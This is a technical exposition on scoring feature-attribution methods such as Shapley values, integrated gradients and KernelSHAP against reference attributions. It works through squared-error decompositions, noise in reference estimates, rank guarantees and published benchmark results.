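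| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 3.287 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.352 |

All four methods give the correct attributions for a weighted sum, where the reference attribution for a feature is the decrease in output when that feature is set to zero. Problems arise when features depend on each other.

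In the interaction network, the weight of one feature depends on the category of another. Suppose salary has a weight of 1 for young clients and 3 for old ones, with "young" coded as 0. For an old client with a salary of 1, the output is 3. Lee and colleagues define the reference by removing salary first and age second, which gives 3 to salary and 0 to age. Shapley values average over both orders, which gives 2 to salary and 1 to age, so an exact Shapley calculation would have a positive error against this reference.

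In the conflict network, one feature cancels the effect of another. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output by itself and its partner cancels that effect completely. The reference now removes the partner first, which gives 1 to the feature and −1 to the partner. The Shapley values are 0.5 and −0.5. Lee and colleagues explain that the gradient methods give 0 to both, because the conflict pushes the gradients inside the network to zero.

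However, complete cancellation is also an interaction in which the first feature's weight is 1 in one category and 0 in the other. The rule for the interaction network would give the same input a reference of 0 and 0, which the gradient methods would match exactly. They score poorly here because of the choice of which feature to remove first.

KernelSHAP's errors have another source. It estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for sampled subsets. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods based on linear fits do badly on strongly non-linear models. This can't fully explain KernelSHAP's errors, because Liu and colleagues' formulas show that with enough samples the regression gives the exact Shapley values of any model. Averaging over random orders estimates the same values, so KernelSHAP's larger errors must come mostly from the estimation.

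Hand-built models are most useful where nobody disputes the correct attribution. In one classifier from Lee and colleagues, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they have no effect on the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features zero attribution, but the version in Captum, a widely used library, had an average error of 62.9. The original method applies a normalisation step to the logits, but Captum applied it to the probabilities. Correcting this brought the error to zero.

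### Synthetic data and suppressor variables

The cheapest reference comes from a formula that generates the data. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, used this approach to test attribution methods on a trained network with 20 input features and three classes. In the linear task, each class's score is a weighted sum of the first five features, the label is the class with the highest score after a little random noise, and the other 15 features are irrelevant. With $W_{cj}$ for the weight of feature $j$ in the score for class $c$, the reference is

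$$r_j = \frac{|W_{cj}(x_j - \bar{x}_j)|}{\sum_{l=1}^{5} |W_{cl}(x_l - \bar{x}_l)|}.$$

This is the linear contribution relative to the mean, without its sign and rescaled so that the total is 1.

The formula describes the data, but the network may compute something else. Katakam therefore scores attributions only on test cases that the network classified correctly (about 92% in the linear task), since a wrong answer may come from other features. A correct answer may also come from other features, as it did for the network that ignored the central objects. Training on labels doesn't determine the class scores either, because a network can add the same function of the input to all three scores without changing any predicted class.

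A related problem is that the network may use the irrelevant features. On a task with curved terms, Katakam's own method put 24% of its attribution on them, compared with 41% for SHAP, so it was scored as better. That method suppresses directions in which the network's output changes little on average over the training data. But the network had reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, so it must have memorised some of those labels, quite possibly using the irrelevant features. Some of SHAP's 41% may therefore correctly describe the network.

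The reference for the curved tasks is also open to dispute. Katakam multiplies the slope of the true formula by the feature's value. For one score, $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$, this rule gives $x_0$ 21% of the total and $x_1$ 79% at (1, 1). Setting only $x_0$ or only $x_1$ to zero instead lowers the score by 0.84 or 1, respectively, so the shares become 46% and 54%.

A reference that assigns zero to every feature unrelated to the target can be wrong even when the model is perfect. The model may use suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the target but improve the prediction. Suppose the target is the brightness $y$ of an object. One pixel records the object plus the glare of a lamp, $x_1 = y + n$, and a background pixel records only the glare, $x_2 = n$. If the glare is independent of the object, the background pixel has no correlation with the target, but the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which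 gives that pixel a weight of −1. With $y = 2$ and $n = 3$, the contributions relative to a baseline of zero are 5 and −3, so the reference would penalise a method for correctly reporting −3 for the background pixel.

The 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' retraining example worked in the same way. Zero is a sensible reference value for whether a feature carries information about the target, but a test of faithfulness needs the value that reflects what the model did, which is −3. A generating formula supplies that value only if someone also checks what the model computes.

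### What counts as the true contribution

Even when the model is fully known, the reference attribution depends on the value that replaces each pixel. Pixel A in the six-pixel image contributes 8 × 0.5 = 4 relative to black. If A is instead replaced with half its brightness, 0.25, its contribution becomes 8 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 2. The exact attribution is then (2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0). The total change in output also falls from 10 to 8, so both versions satisfy completeness. "Swapped", which wrongly ranked B above A when the replacement was black, now has the right pixel at the top.

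Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways to average over the data instead of choosing one replacement value. Marginal Shapley values draw the removed features without regard to those that remain, while conditional ones draw them from inputs that match the remaining features. Suppose that A's average brightness is 0.25 and that E always has the same brightness as A, while the other pixels vary independently. The marginal values are then 2 for A and 0 for E. In the conditional version, knowing either pixel reveals the other, so whichever comes first in an ordering gets the whole 2. Each receives 1 on average, although the model gives E a weight of zero. Chen and colleagues note that spreading credit to features the model doesn't use may be undesirable. It could suit someone who wants to know which features are informative.

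Huang and Marques-Silva reject Shapley values as a standard and propose an alternative based on logic. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) lists ways Shapley values can conflict with relevance: an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero value, a relevant feature can have a value of zero, and both can happen in the same prediction.

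A two-feature model shows the first conflict. Its output is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 1), $x_1 = 0$ guarantees an output of 0, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. If we average absent features over their two possible values, the expected output is 1/4 when neither feature is known, 1/2 when only $x_2$ is known, and 0 whenever $x_1$ is known. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is therefore ½(1/2 − 1/4) + ½(0 − 0) = 1/8, even though $x_2$ is irrelevant.

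The opposite conflict arises when a model assigns class 1 to (1, 1), class 0 to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class 3 to (0, 0). At (1, 1), neither feature alone guarantees class 1, so both are relevant. But the average output is also 1, and both Shapley values are zero.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values, and any tool based on them, are fundamentally flawed for this purpose because they may lead people to overlook important features or examine unimportant ones. It suggests that the flaw comes from averaging over all subsets of features, some of which should not count in an explanation even though every coalition is acceptable in game theory.

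*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the definition of the Shapley value used in the examples is well established and is the one Lundberg and Lee proposed. This responds to the possible objection that the examples depend on that particular definition. The paper adds that Shapley values also fail to correlate with the information from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to change the prediction.

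A better reply is that relevance and contribution are different quantities. The 1/8 in the first example is an average over four possible replacements for the input, and only (1, 0) gives $x_2$ any credit. From that starting point, raising $x_2$ alone changes the output from 0 to 1, so $x_2$ affects the comparison even though it can't affect the final answer. In the second example, the output equals the average, so there is no net change to divide. *Disproving XAI Myths* assumes that a correct measure of importance must be closely tied to relevance, and a defender of Shapley values can reject that assumption. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

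This reply defends Shapley values for the question they are defined to answer, but users often have a different one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. The result holds for moderately rich model classes, including neural networks, and for tasks such as finding spurious features and advising people how to change a decision.

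For a model with one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, regardless of how $f$ behaves between the two points. Two functions can agree at $x$ and $x'$ while one is rising at $x$ and the other is falling, so a user can't tell from the attribution whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output. The user could find out by running the model at a slightly higher $x$. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise find that repeated runs of the model can do better than complex attribution methods once the task is defined. They show that these methods can fail, not that they always do, but a perfect score against a Shapley reference is still no evidence that an attribution will help with such a task.

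### Which methods a reference is fair to

Using Shapley values as the reference also makes the comparison circular. The error of a Shapley value estimator approaches zero with more computation, but a method with a different target has some error that more computation can't remove. In the earlier example with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the Shapley values (½, ½) and the integrated gradients (1, 0) differ by ½ on both features. If the exact Shapley values are the reference, SHAP has lower error than integrated gradients in this example because of the choice of reference.

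The comparison is fair when every candidate has the same target. Liu and colleagues' comparison is fair because all their candidates estimate the same Shapley values with the same replacement and the same number of runs. Their own estimator, EASE, had the lowest error over most of the range of run counts. This result supports a claim about accuracy for a given number of runs, but not a claim that EASE explains models better than integrated gradients does.

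A simple check for any reference is to ask which methods would match it exactly with unlimited computation. Exact Shapley values would not match the reference for the interaction network of Lee and colleagues. For an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all match as long as they use the same replacement value. Such a model can therefore expose errors in any of the three without favouring one. It can't test how a method divides an interaction between features, because that requires a reference based on one method's definition.

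## Computing squared error against the reference

Write $a_i$ for the candidate's attribution to feature $i$ and $r_i$ for the reference attribution. The mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - r_i)^2.$$

The square root of the MSE, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the model's output. In the six-pixel example, "swapped" is wrong by 0.6 on two pixels, so its MSE is (0.36 + 0.36)/6 = 0.12 and its RMSE is 0.35. "Object" has errors of −3, 1, 1, −0.5, 2 and 0, which give an MSE of 15.25/6 = 2.54 and an RMSE of 1.59. "Offset" is wrong by 2 on every pixel, so its MSE is 4 and its RMSE is 2. It ranks last by squared error, although its pixel-flipping curve is the same as the truth's.

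The relative form divides the squared distance by the reference's own squared size:

$$\frac{\sum_i (a_i - r_i)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

Liu and colleagues use this form to compare Shapley estimators across tasks whose outputs have different units. The example's reference has a squared size of 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30, so "swapped" scores 0.024, "object" 0.51 and "offset" 0.8.

### Splitting the error into three parts

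An MSE of 4 doesn't show what kind of mistake the attribution makes. To find out, let $m_a$ and $m_r$ be the means of the two attributions over the features, $s_a$ and $s_r$ their standard deviations (dividing by $n$), and $c$ their correlation. The average of a set of squared numbers is the square of their mean plus their variance. The differences $a_i - r_i$ have mean $m_a - m_r$ and variance $s_a^2 + s_r^2 - 2c\,s_a s_r$. Since $s_a^2 + s_r^2 = (s_a - s_r)^2 + 2 s_a s_r$,

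$$\text{MSE} = (m_a - m_r)^2 + (s_a - s_r)^2 + 2\,s_a s_r\,(1 - c).$$

| Attribution | MSE | From the means | From the spreads | From imperfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Swapped" | 0.12 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.119 |
| "Object" | 2.54 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 2.528 |
| "Offset" | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact, doubled | 5.00 | 2.78 | 2.22 | 0 |
| Exact, squared | 30.67 | 11.11 | 18.84 | 0.72 |

All of the error in "offset" comes from the difference between its mean and the reference's, while nearly all of the error in "object" comes from giving credit to the wrong pixels. The means differ only when the totals differ, so the error from the means is zero whenever the candidate and the reference both satisfy completeness.

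An ordering can't show the first two parts and shows only some of the third. Squaring the exact contributions gives (16, 9, 4, 1, 0, 0), which has the right order but a correlation of 0.96 with the originals, because squaring is not linear.

### Comparing with an empty map and a uniform map

An MSE has no natural scale, so it needs a baseline, such as the MSE of a map that contains no information about individual features. On the example, an all-zero map scores 30/6 = 5.0, or exactly 1 in the relative form. A uniform map, which gives every pixel 10/6, scores 2.22, the variance of the reference. The uniform map requires only the model's outputs on the original image and the fully replaced one, yet it has a lower error than both "object" and "offset".

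"Object" has a higher MSE than the uniform map because its values vary too much for how weakly they correlate with the reference. By the formula above, a map with the right total beats the uniform map only when $s_a < 2c\,s_r$. The correlation for "Object" is 0.40, so its standard deviation would have to be below about 1.18, but it is 1.41. Moving each of its values 58% of the way towards their average would lower its MSE from 2.54 to 1.88 without changing the order of the pixels. A method can therefore lower its MSE by flattening its attributions when they are uncertain. This makes sense if the attributions are meant as estimates, but the flatter map gives no better idea of which pixels matter.

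The same comparison helps in reading published tables. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies data from several sites, such as hospitals, that record different features. Its attributions describe how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole population, not to one output. One simulation uses a linear model with ten independent features and weights of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. With squared-error loss, each feature's Shapley value is its weight squared, so the reference runs from 1 down to 0.01. The simplest method tested drops every feature that any site lacks, which leaves only the four least important ones, and its error is 2.492. The paper adds up the squared errors instead of averaging them, so an all-zero map would score 2.533, barely worse than this method, and a uniform map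 with the right total would score 1.05.

### Rescaling before scoring

Some methods don't claim to produce contributions in units of output, so it may seem fair to rescale every map before computing the error. The results depend on how this is done:

| Attribution | As given | Multiplied to sum to 10 | Shifted to sum to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Swapped" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "Object" | 2.54 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
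| "Offset" | 4.00 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Uniform | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| All zeros | 5.00 | impossible | 2.22 |

Multiplying "offset" by 10/22 moves it from third place to second, ahead of "object". Subtracting an equal share of the excess from each pixel instead turns it into the exact attribution and moves it to first place. Shifting to the correct total can never raise the MSE, because it removes the part of the error that comes from the means and leaves the other two parts unchanged. Multiplying can raise the MSE greatly when positive and negative values nearly cancel. For example, the attribution (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −9) is correct for five of its six pixels and has an MSE of 13.5. Its total is 1, so rescaling it to 10 multiplies every value by 10 and raises the MSE to 1,755.

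If a method is meant to divide up the change in output among the features, its attributions should be scored without rescaling. For example, if age contributes $40 to an insurance premium and the method attributes $60 to it, rescaling could hide the error. Rescaling is reasonable for a method meant to show only relative importance, provided that every candidate is rescaled the same way and the scores for the unscaled maps are also reported.

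Rescaling can also make every error look small. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) altered image classifiers so that their outputs stayed almost the same but their attribution maps showed the number 42. To compare the maps with this target, they took absolute values, rescaled each map to sum to 1, and computed the MSE, a correlation and a structural similarity index. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, and two non-negative maps that each sum to 1 have an MSE of at most 2/1,024, or about 0.002, even if they highlight entirely different pixels. An MSE near zero is therefore not evidence of high similarity here, although the paper describes the MSE as an absolute measure that can be read this way. The correlation and the structural similarity index don't have this problem.

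### Large features, small features and signs

Squaring gives the largest errors most of the weight. Pixel A alone accounts for 9 of the 15.25 units of squared error in "object". Squaring also gives more weight to pictures with large outputs. If two pictures have the same relative error but one has an output of 100 and the other an output of 10, the first contributes a hundred times as much to the average MSE. Dividing each picture's error by the squared size of its own reference fixes this, but a picture whose reference is close to zero can then dominate. Dividing the total squared error over all pictures by the total squared size of their references avoids such extreme ratios, but large outputs again count for more.

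Squared error penalizes a wrong sign only slightly when the contribution is small. If a pixel contributes 0.1 and an attribution gives it −0.1, the squared error is 0.04, the same as for reporting 4.2 instead of 4 for pixel A. A user who wants to know whether a feature counted for or against a decision would care much more about the wrong sign. Counting wrong signs separately, only for features whose reference value is clearly different from zero, would reveal these mistakes.

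Percentage error divides each error by the feature's own reference value, so small features matter as much as large ones. It is undefined where the reference value is zero, as it is for pixels E and F. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, report both MSE and percentage error, and they add a separate test for near-zero values. In that test, the "features" are 20 training examples, and the Shapley values divide up a classifier's accuracy. After rescaling the values to sum to 1, they add up the absolute errors on examples whose true value is at most 0.01 in size. Averaging over random orders gives a total error of 0.021, while a version of KernelSHAP gives 0.644, almost two thirds of the total value.

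In a large image, averaging can hide the important errors. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any chosen target map, some classifier behaves exactly like the original on the data but has a gradient with an MSE of at most $d/D$ from that target. Here $D$ is the number of input dimensions, and $d$ is the much smaller number of directions in which the data vary. This classifier's gradient matches the target in all but $d$ components, and they scale the maps so that no component's squared error exceeds 1, which gives the bound. By the same arithmetic, a map could be as wrong as possible on 500 of an image's 50,176 pixels, exact on the rest, and still have an MSE of no more than 0.01. Those 500 pixels might be the only ones the model uses. Comparing the map's MSE with that of an all-zero map guards against mistaking such a low score for accuracy, because the all-zero map's MSE would also be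 tiny.

### Noise in the reference

Write a sampled reference as $r_i + e_i$, where the noise $e_i$ has mean zero and variance $v_i$ and is independent of the candidate. The cross term vanishes on average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a_i - r_i - e_i)^2\bigr] = (a_i - r_i)^2 + v_i.$$

The expected MSE is therefore too high by the average variance of the reference. If the variance is 0.1 for every pixel in the example, the exact attribution has an expected score of 0.1 instead of 0, and "swapped" has 0.22 instead of 0.12. The difference between them is still 0.12, but the expected score of "swapped" is now only about twice that of the exact attribution.

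On a single image, the noise can also reverse the ranking. "Swapped" scores better than the exact attribution whenever the noise raises B relative to A by more than 0.6, which happens about 9% of the time with normally distributed noise of this size. Averaging over many images with independent references makes a reversal less likely, but the scores stay above their true level.

A second, independent reference run solves this. If the two runs give $r_i'$ and $r_i''$, the average of $(a_i - r_i')(a_i - r_i'')$ over the features is an unbiased estimate of the true MSE, because the noise in the two runs is uncorrelated. The estimate can be slightly negative for a very good attribution.

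The reference should not include the candidate's own samples. Suppose that one run of the model gives an estimate with variance $\sigma^2$, the candidate averages $m$ runs, and the reference averages $M$. If the two use separate runs, the expected squared difference is $\sigma^2/m + \sigma^2/M$. If the reference includes the candidate's runs, the expected squared difference falls to $\sigma^2/m - \sigma^2/M$, which makes the candidate look more accurate than it is.

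Liu and colleagues avoided this in their income task by computing the reference independently. The reference used 20 times the largest budget, so at that budget, the measured error of a candidate using the same estimator as the reference would be about 5% too high. For a candidate with a quarter of that estimator's variance, the excess would be 20%. Noise in the reference therefore hides part of the advantage of the best estimators.

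### When a low error guarantees the right order

A small enough MSE does guarantee the correct ranking. Let $g$ be the smallest gap between two different reference values. Suppose the candidate reverses or ties features $i$ and $j$, with $r_i > r_j$ but $a_i \le a_j$. The errors on the two features must together close a gap of at least $g$, so their sizes add up to at least $g$. The cheapest way to do this is to split the gap equally, with an error of $g/2$ on each feature. Their squared errors then add up to $g^2/2$. Hence, if

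$$n \cdot \text{MSE} < \frac{g^2}{2},$$

no pair with different reference values can be in the wrong order.

In the example, $g$ is 1 and the limit is 0.5. Moving 0.5 from A to B reaches the limit exactly and produces a tie, so the condition can't be weakened. "Swapped" has a total squared error of 0.72, which is above the limit, and it reverses the two pixels. But an error above the limit doesn't always change the order. "Offset" has a total of 24 and a perfect order. A constant shift never affects the order, so subtracting the part of the error that comes from the difference in means gives a more useful test. "Offset" then passes with an error of zero.

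For an image, the condition is practically impossible to meet. If 50,176 pixels have different reference values between 0 and 1, the smallest gap is at most 1/50,175, even with perfectly even spacing. The MSE would have to be below 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which means an RMSE below 6.3 × 10⁻⁸. That is about the distance between neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1, so rounding the attribution to single precision could alone cause much of the permitted error. Real maps have many nearly equal values, so they would need even greater precision.

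A weaker guarantee, that the top $k$ features are the right ones in any order, is sometimes possible. It replaces $g$ with the gap between the $k$th and the next reference value. Even so, a gap of 0.5 in the middle of that image would require an MSE below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The condition is also strict for small tables of data. In the ten-feature linear model of Li and colleagues, the two smallest reference values are 0.04 and 0.01, so the total squared error would have to be below 0.00045 to meet it. Their best estimator, which has access to data the others lack, has an error of 0.032, yet its average rank correlation with the truth rounds to 1.00. When the order matters, it is better to measure it directly.

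### How researchers compare Shapley estimators

In 2019, Ancona and colleagues compared estimators by RMSE and Spearman's rank correlation on three networks of increasing input size:

| Task | Features | Inputs explained | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | 100 | exact, 262,144 runs per input |
| Patterns in DNA | 200 | 50 | about 800,000 sampling iterations per input |
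| Handwritten digits | 784 | 50 | long sampling, 6 million runs |

Their own method, DASP, calculates the network's approximate average output over random subsets of each size instead of sampling subsets. To keep the comparison fair, they counted each DASP run twice, because it carries a variance as well as a mean through the network. DASP came closer to the reference than integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or occlusion, none of which converges to Shapley values. Sampling does converge to them, and it eventually came closer to the reference than DASP, but only after many more runs.

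An estimator can have a larger squared error than another but rank the values more accurately, even when both estimate the same values. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much each of ten participants contributed to a jointly trained model of hotel reviews. One estimator drew its orderings of the participants from a Sobol sequence, which spreads samples evenly, and another took separate samples for each group size. The Sobol estimator had seven times the MSE of the other (0.0117 against 0.00167) but reversed fewer pairs of participants, an average of 5 out of 45 compared with 7.2. With only five trials, the difference in reversals is about twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence at best. Other differences in their tables have even less support. On a wine dataset, simple random sampling averaged 0.4 reversals and the estimator with separate samples had none, but the 0.4 comes from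 one reversed pair in one of the five trials, counted in both directions.

For an unbiased estimator that averages $m$ independent samples, the expected squared error is a constant divided by $m$. Halving the RMSE therefore takes four times as many runs, and an estimator with half the squared error of another at the same number of runs needs half as many to match its accuracy. Liu and colleagues designed their estimator, EASE, to make that constant small. It uses 20% of its runs as trials to fit a simple substitute for the model and decide which subset sizes to sample more often. It then calculates the substitute's Shapley values exactly and uses the remaining runs to estimate the correction, which varies less between samples when the substitute is better.

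Part of the EASE evaluation uses artificial functions with known Shapley values. Each function is a sum of terms, each adding a fixed amount when every feature in a particular group is present. The Shapley value splits that amount equally among the group's features, so the reference is exact even with 160 features, where listing every subset would be impossible. With 40 features, EASE had a lower relative squared error than three existing estimators at every budget, with both sides of each comparison using the same type of substitute. Its lead over the closest competitor shrank as single features and pairs accounted for more of the function, because the simple substitute then left less for EASE's choice of samples to improve. The curves average ten runs on one randomly drawn function per setting, so they show how much the estimators vary between runs but not how much the result depends on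 the function.

Liu and colleagues summarise a whole curve by averaging the relative root error over budgets from 80 to 4,000 runs per feature. An estimator can have a lower average error than another but a higher error at the budget a user has, so the curve is more useful for choosing an estimator.

Li and colleagues report error and rank correlation together, as Ancona and colleagues did. Their method, FUSHAP, starts from a small set of complete records and uses the incomplete records from other sites to reduce the noise. The table gives its total squared error and rank correlation in three simulations with ten features, averaged over 100 runs, along with those of two simpler methods:

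| Method | Linear | With interactions | Non-polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSHAP | 0.052, rank 0.98 | 0.065, rank 0.98 | 0.020, rank 0.94 |
| Complete records only | 0.175, rank 0.98 | 0.550, rank 0.97 | 0.061, rank 0.95 |
| Missing values filled with means | 0.118, rank 0.99 | 0.129, rank 0.98 | 0.062, rank 0.86 |

In the model with interactions, using only the complete records gives more than eight times FUSHAP's error but nearly the same ranking. In the non-polynomial model, the two simpler methods have almost equal errors, but one ranks the features clearly better. Someone who needs only the ranking would gain little from FUSHAP in any of the three models.

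Repeated runs also let one divide the expected error into squared bias and variance. The bias is the difference between the estimator's average and the reference, and the variance measures how much the estimates scatter around that average. More samples of the same kind reduce only the variance. Li and colleagues describe the estimator that uses only complete records as having low bias, but in the model with interactions, squared bias accounts for 0.367 of its total error of 0.550. The population at the site with complete records differs slightly from the one they want to describe, and collecting more records there wouldn't correct that.

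The bias is much smaller in their test on Alzheimer's patients, where the complete records are a random sample from the same population. For a neural network with nine features, using only those records gives an error of 7.07, of which 6.47 is variance. Filling in the missing values with means reduces the variance to 0.45 but raises the squared bias to 21.09, so the total error is about three times as large. FUSHAP has an error of 1.79. Li and colleagues computed the reference for this test once, from 300 sampled subsets, and used it for every run. Its sampling error therefore doesn't average out and counts as bias in every method's score. Nine features have only 512 subsets in total, and using all of them would have removed this error.

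## Scoring size without a reference

We can test the sizes in a candidate attribution without a reference by removing some features and measuring how far the model's output falls. If pixel A has an attribution of 4 and pixel B has an attribution of 3, removing both should lower the output by 7. The scores below compare the predicted drop with the actual one. Like pixel flipping, they need a replacement value for the removed features.

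### Infidelity and sensitivity-n

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual change in output. Their general definition subtracts a random vector $I$ from the input:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}a - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here the attribution $a$ multiplies the change in the input, so it has to be a slope. If an attribution lists contributions instead, the predicted fall in the output from removing a set $S$ is the sum of $a_i$ over $S$. "Swapped" predicts a fall of 3.4 for removing A alone, but the output falls by 4, so the squared error is 0.36. It correctly predicts a fall of 7 for removing A and B together.

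In an additive model, the gap for a removed set is the sum of the attribution errors $d_i = a_i - r_i$ in that set. If the test removes one randomly chosen pixel at a time, infidelity is therefore the MSE, obtained without a reference. If it removes each pixel independently with probability ½, infidelity is

$$\tfrac14\sum_i d_i^2 + \tfrac14\Bigl(\sum_i d_i\Bigr)^2.$$

| Attribution | One pixel removed | Each pixel removed with probability ½ |
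|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 |
| "Swapped" | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| "Object" | 2.54 | 3.88 |
| "Offset" | 4.00 | 42.0 |
| Uniform | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| All zeros | 5.00 | 32.5 |

Errors with the same sign add up when several pixels are removed at once, so "offset" scores worse than an empty map in the last column. The uniform map still scores better than "object".

Infidelity doesn't need a reference attribution, but when features interact, the choice of removals also determines which attribution scores best. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so if the test removes one at a time, the best attribution is (0, 0), which is also what occlusion gives. If each feature is removed independently with probability ½, the best attribution is (⅓, ⅓), with an infidelity of 0.083, compared with 0.125 for the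 exact Shapley values (½, ½). If the test always removes both, the score depends only on the sum of the two attribution values.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, train a network to output attributions for all 196 patches of an image in one pass. The training loss is the squared difference between the model's output on a subset of patches and the output that the attributions predict. They draw each subset $S$ of the $n$ patches with probability proportional to $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|-1)!$, excluding the empty and full sets, and require the attributions to satisfy completeness. With this distribution and constraint, the exact Shapley values minimize the loss. For the either-of-two model, the minimum is at (½, ½), where the loss is still ¼.

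Covert and colleagues also prove that the average distance between the network's attributions and the Shapley values is at most $\sqrt{2H(L-L^*)}$. Here $L$ is the loss, $L^*$ is the loss of the exact values, and $H = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}$, which is about 5.85 for 196 patches. If $L$ exceeded $L^*$ by 0.0001, the average distance would be at most 0.034. Since $L^*$ is unknown for a real network, the theorem is better support for the training method than for the accuracy of any one result. The Shapley values are also those of a copy of the classifier fine-tuned to handle missing patches, unless the original was already trained with patches hidden.

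Sensitivity-n, from a 2018 study by Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, uses correlation instead of squared error. The test draws many sets of exactly $n$ features, adds up the attributions in each set, and correlates these sums with the drops in output when each set is removed. It then repeats this for other values of $n$. The name comes from a stricter property, which requires the sum to equal the drop for every set of $n$ features. With $n = 1$, only occlusion's attributions satisfy this property, and with $n$ equal to the number of features, the property is completeness. One attribution can satisfy it for every $n$ only if the model is additive.

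Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every attribution has no effect. Adding a constant to every attribution has no effect either, because all the sets are the same size and their sums change by the same amount. In the six-pixel model, sensitivity-n equals the ordinary correlation between the candidate and the exact contributions for every $n$ from 1 to 5. "Offset" therefore scores a perfect 1, "swapped" 0.97 and "object" 0.40. The offset would lower the correlation if the sets varied in size. When each pixel is removed with probability ½, for example, the correlation for "offset" drops to 0.94.

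### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), the modified score from Walker and colleagues, adds a penalty to the insertion and deletion curves. At step $k$, the model response $R_k$ is the class probability, adjusted so that it never reverses direction and rescaled to run between 0 and 1. The density response $D_k$ is the share of the attribution's total absolute value that lies on the original pixels present at that step. The penalty is the gap between them:

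$$\text{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N}\bigl(R_k - |R_k - D_k|\bigr), \qquad \text{MAS}_{\text{del}} = \frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N}\bigl(R_k + |R_k - D_k|\bigr).$$

Insertion should still be high and deletion low. As a final step, the published procedure clips the penalised curve to between 0 and 1 and rescales it.

For the six-pixel image, with the output divided by 10 as the response, removing A leaves 0.6 of the output. "Offset" still has 16 of its 22 units on the remaining pixels, or 0.73, so the penalty at that step is 0.13. These are the deletion scores before clipping:

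| Attribution | Response | Penalty | MAS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "Swapped" | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| "Offset" | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| "Object" | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

(The formula divides seven values by six, so the responses are 0.083 higher than the areas from the trapezoidal rule.)

Unlike pixel flipping, MAS separates "offset" from the truth. It ranks "object" last, whereas squared error ranked "offset" last. Because MAS works with shares, an attribution twice as large as the correct one gets the same score. Reversing every sign also leaves the score unchanged, because MAS sorts by magnitude and adds absolute values.

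The penalty is zero only if each feature's share of the attribution equals its share of the change in output at the moment it enters or leaves. The implied reference is therefore the set of changes along the attribution's own order, whereas a Shapley value averages over all orders. In the either-of-two model, restoring one feature restores the whole output, but the Shapley values give that feature only half the attribution. The insertion form penalises this gap of ½. It doesn't penalise the attribution (1, 0), although the two features play identical roles.

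In the insertion formula, the term $R_k - |R_k - D_k|$ equals $D_k$ whenever $D_k$ is at most $R_k$, so the model's output cancels out. Class probabilities often rise steeply after a few pixels, so $R_k$ exceeds $D_k$ for most of the test. The score then measures how concentrated the attribution is on its own top pixels.

This matters in Walker and colleagues' main example, a photograph of a warplane. They compare guided backpropagation with left integrated gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that produced a noisier map.

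| | Response | Penalty | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left integrated gradients | 0.992 | 0.183 | 0.809 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.975 | 0.067 | 0.908 |

Left integrated gradients ranks above guided backpropagation under plain insertion, but the penalty reverses the order. The responses are so close to 1 that the model can have had little influence on the final scores. The area under $D_k$ alone must lie between 0.809 and 0.825 for left integrated gradients and between 0.908 and 0.958 for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation therefore scores higher with the penalty because its map is more concentrated.

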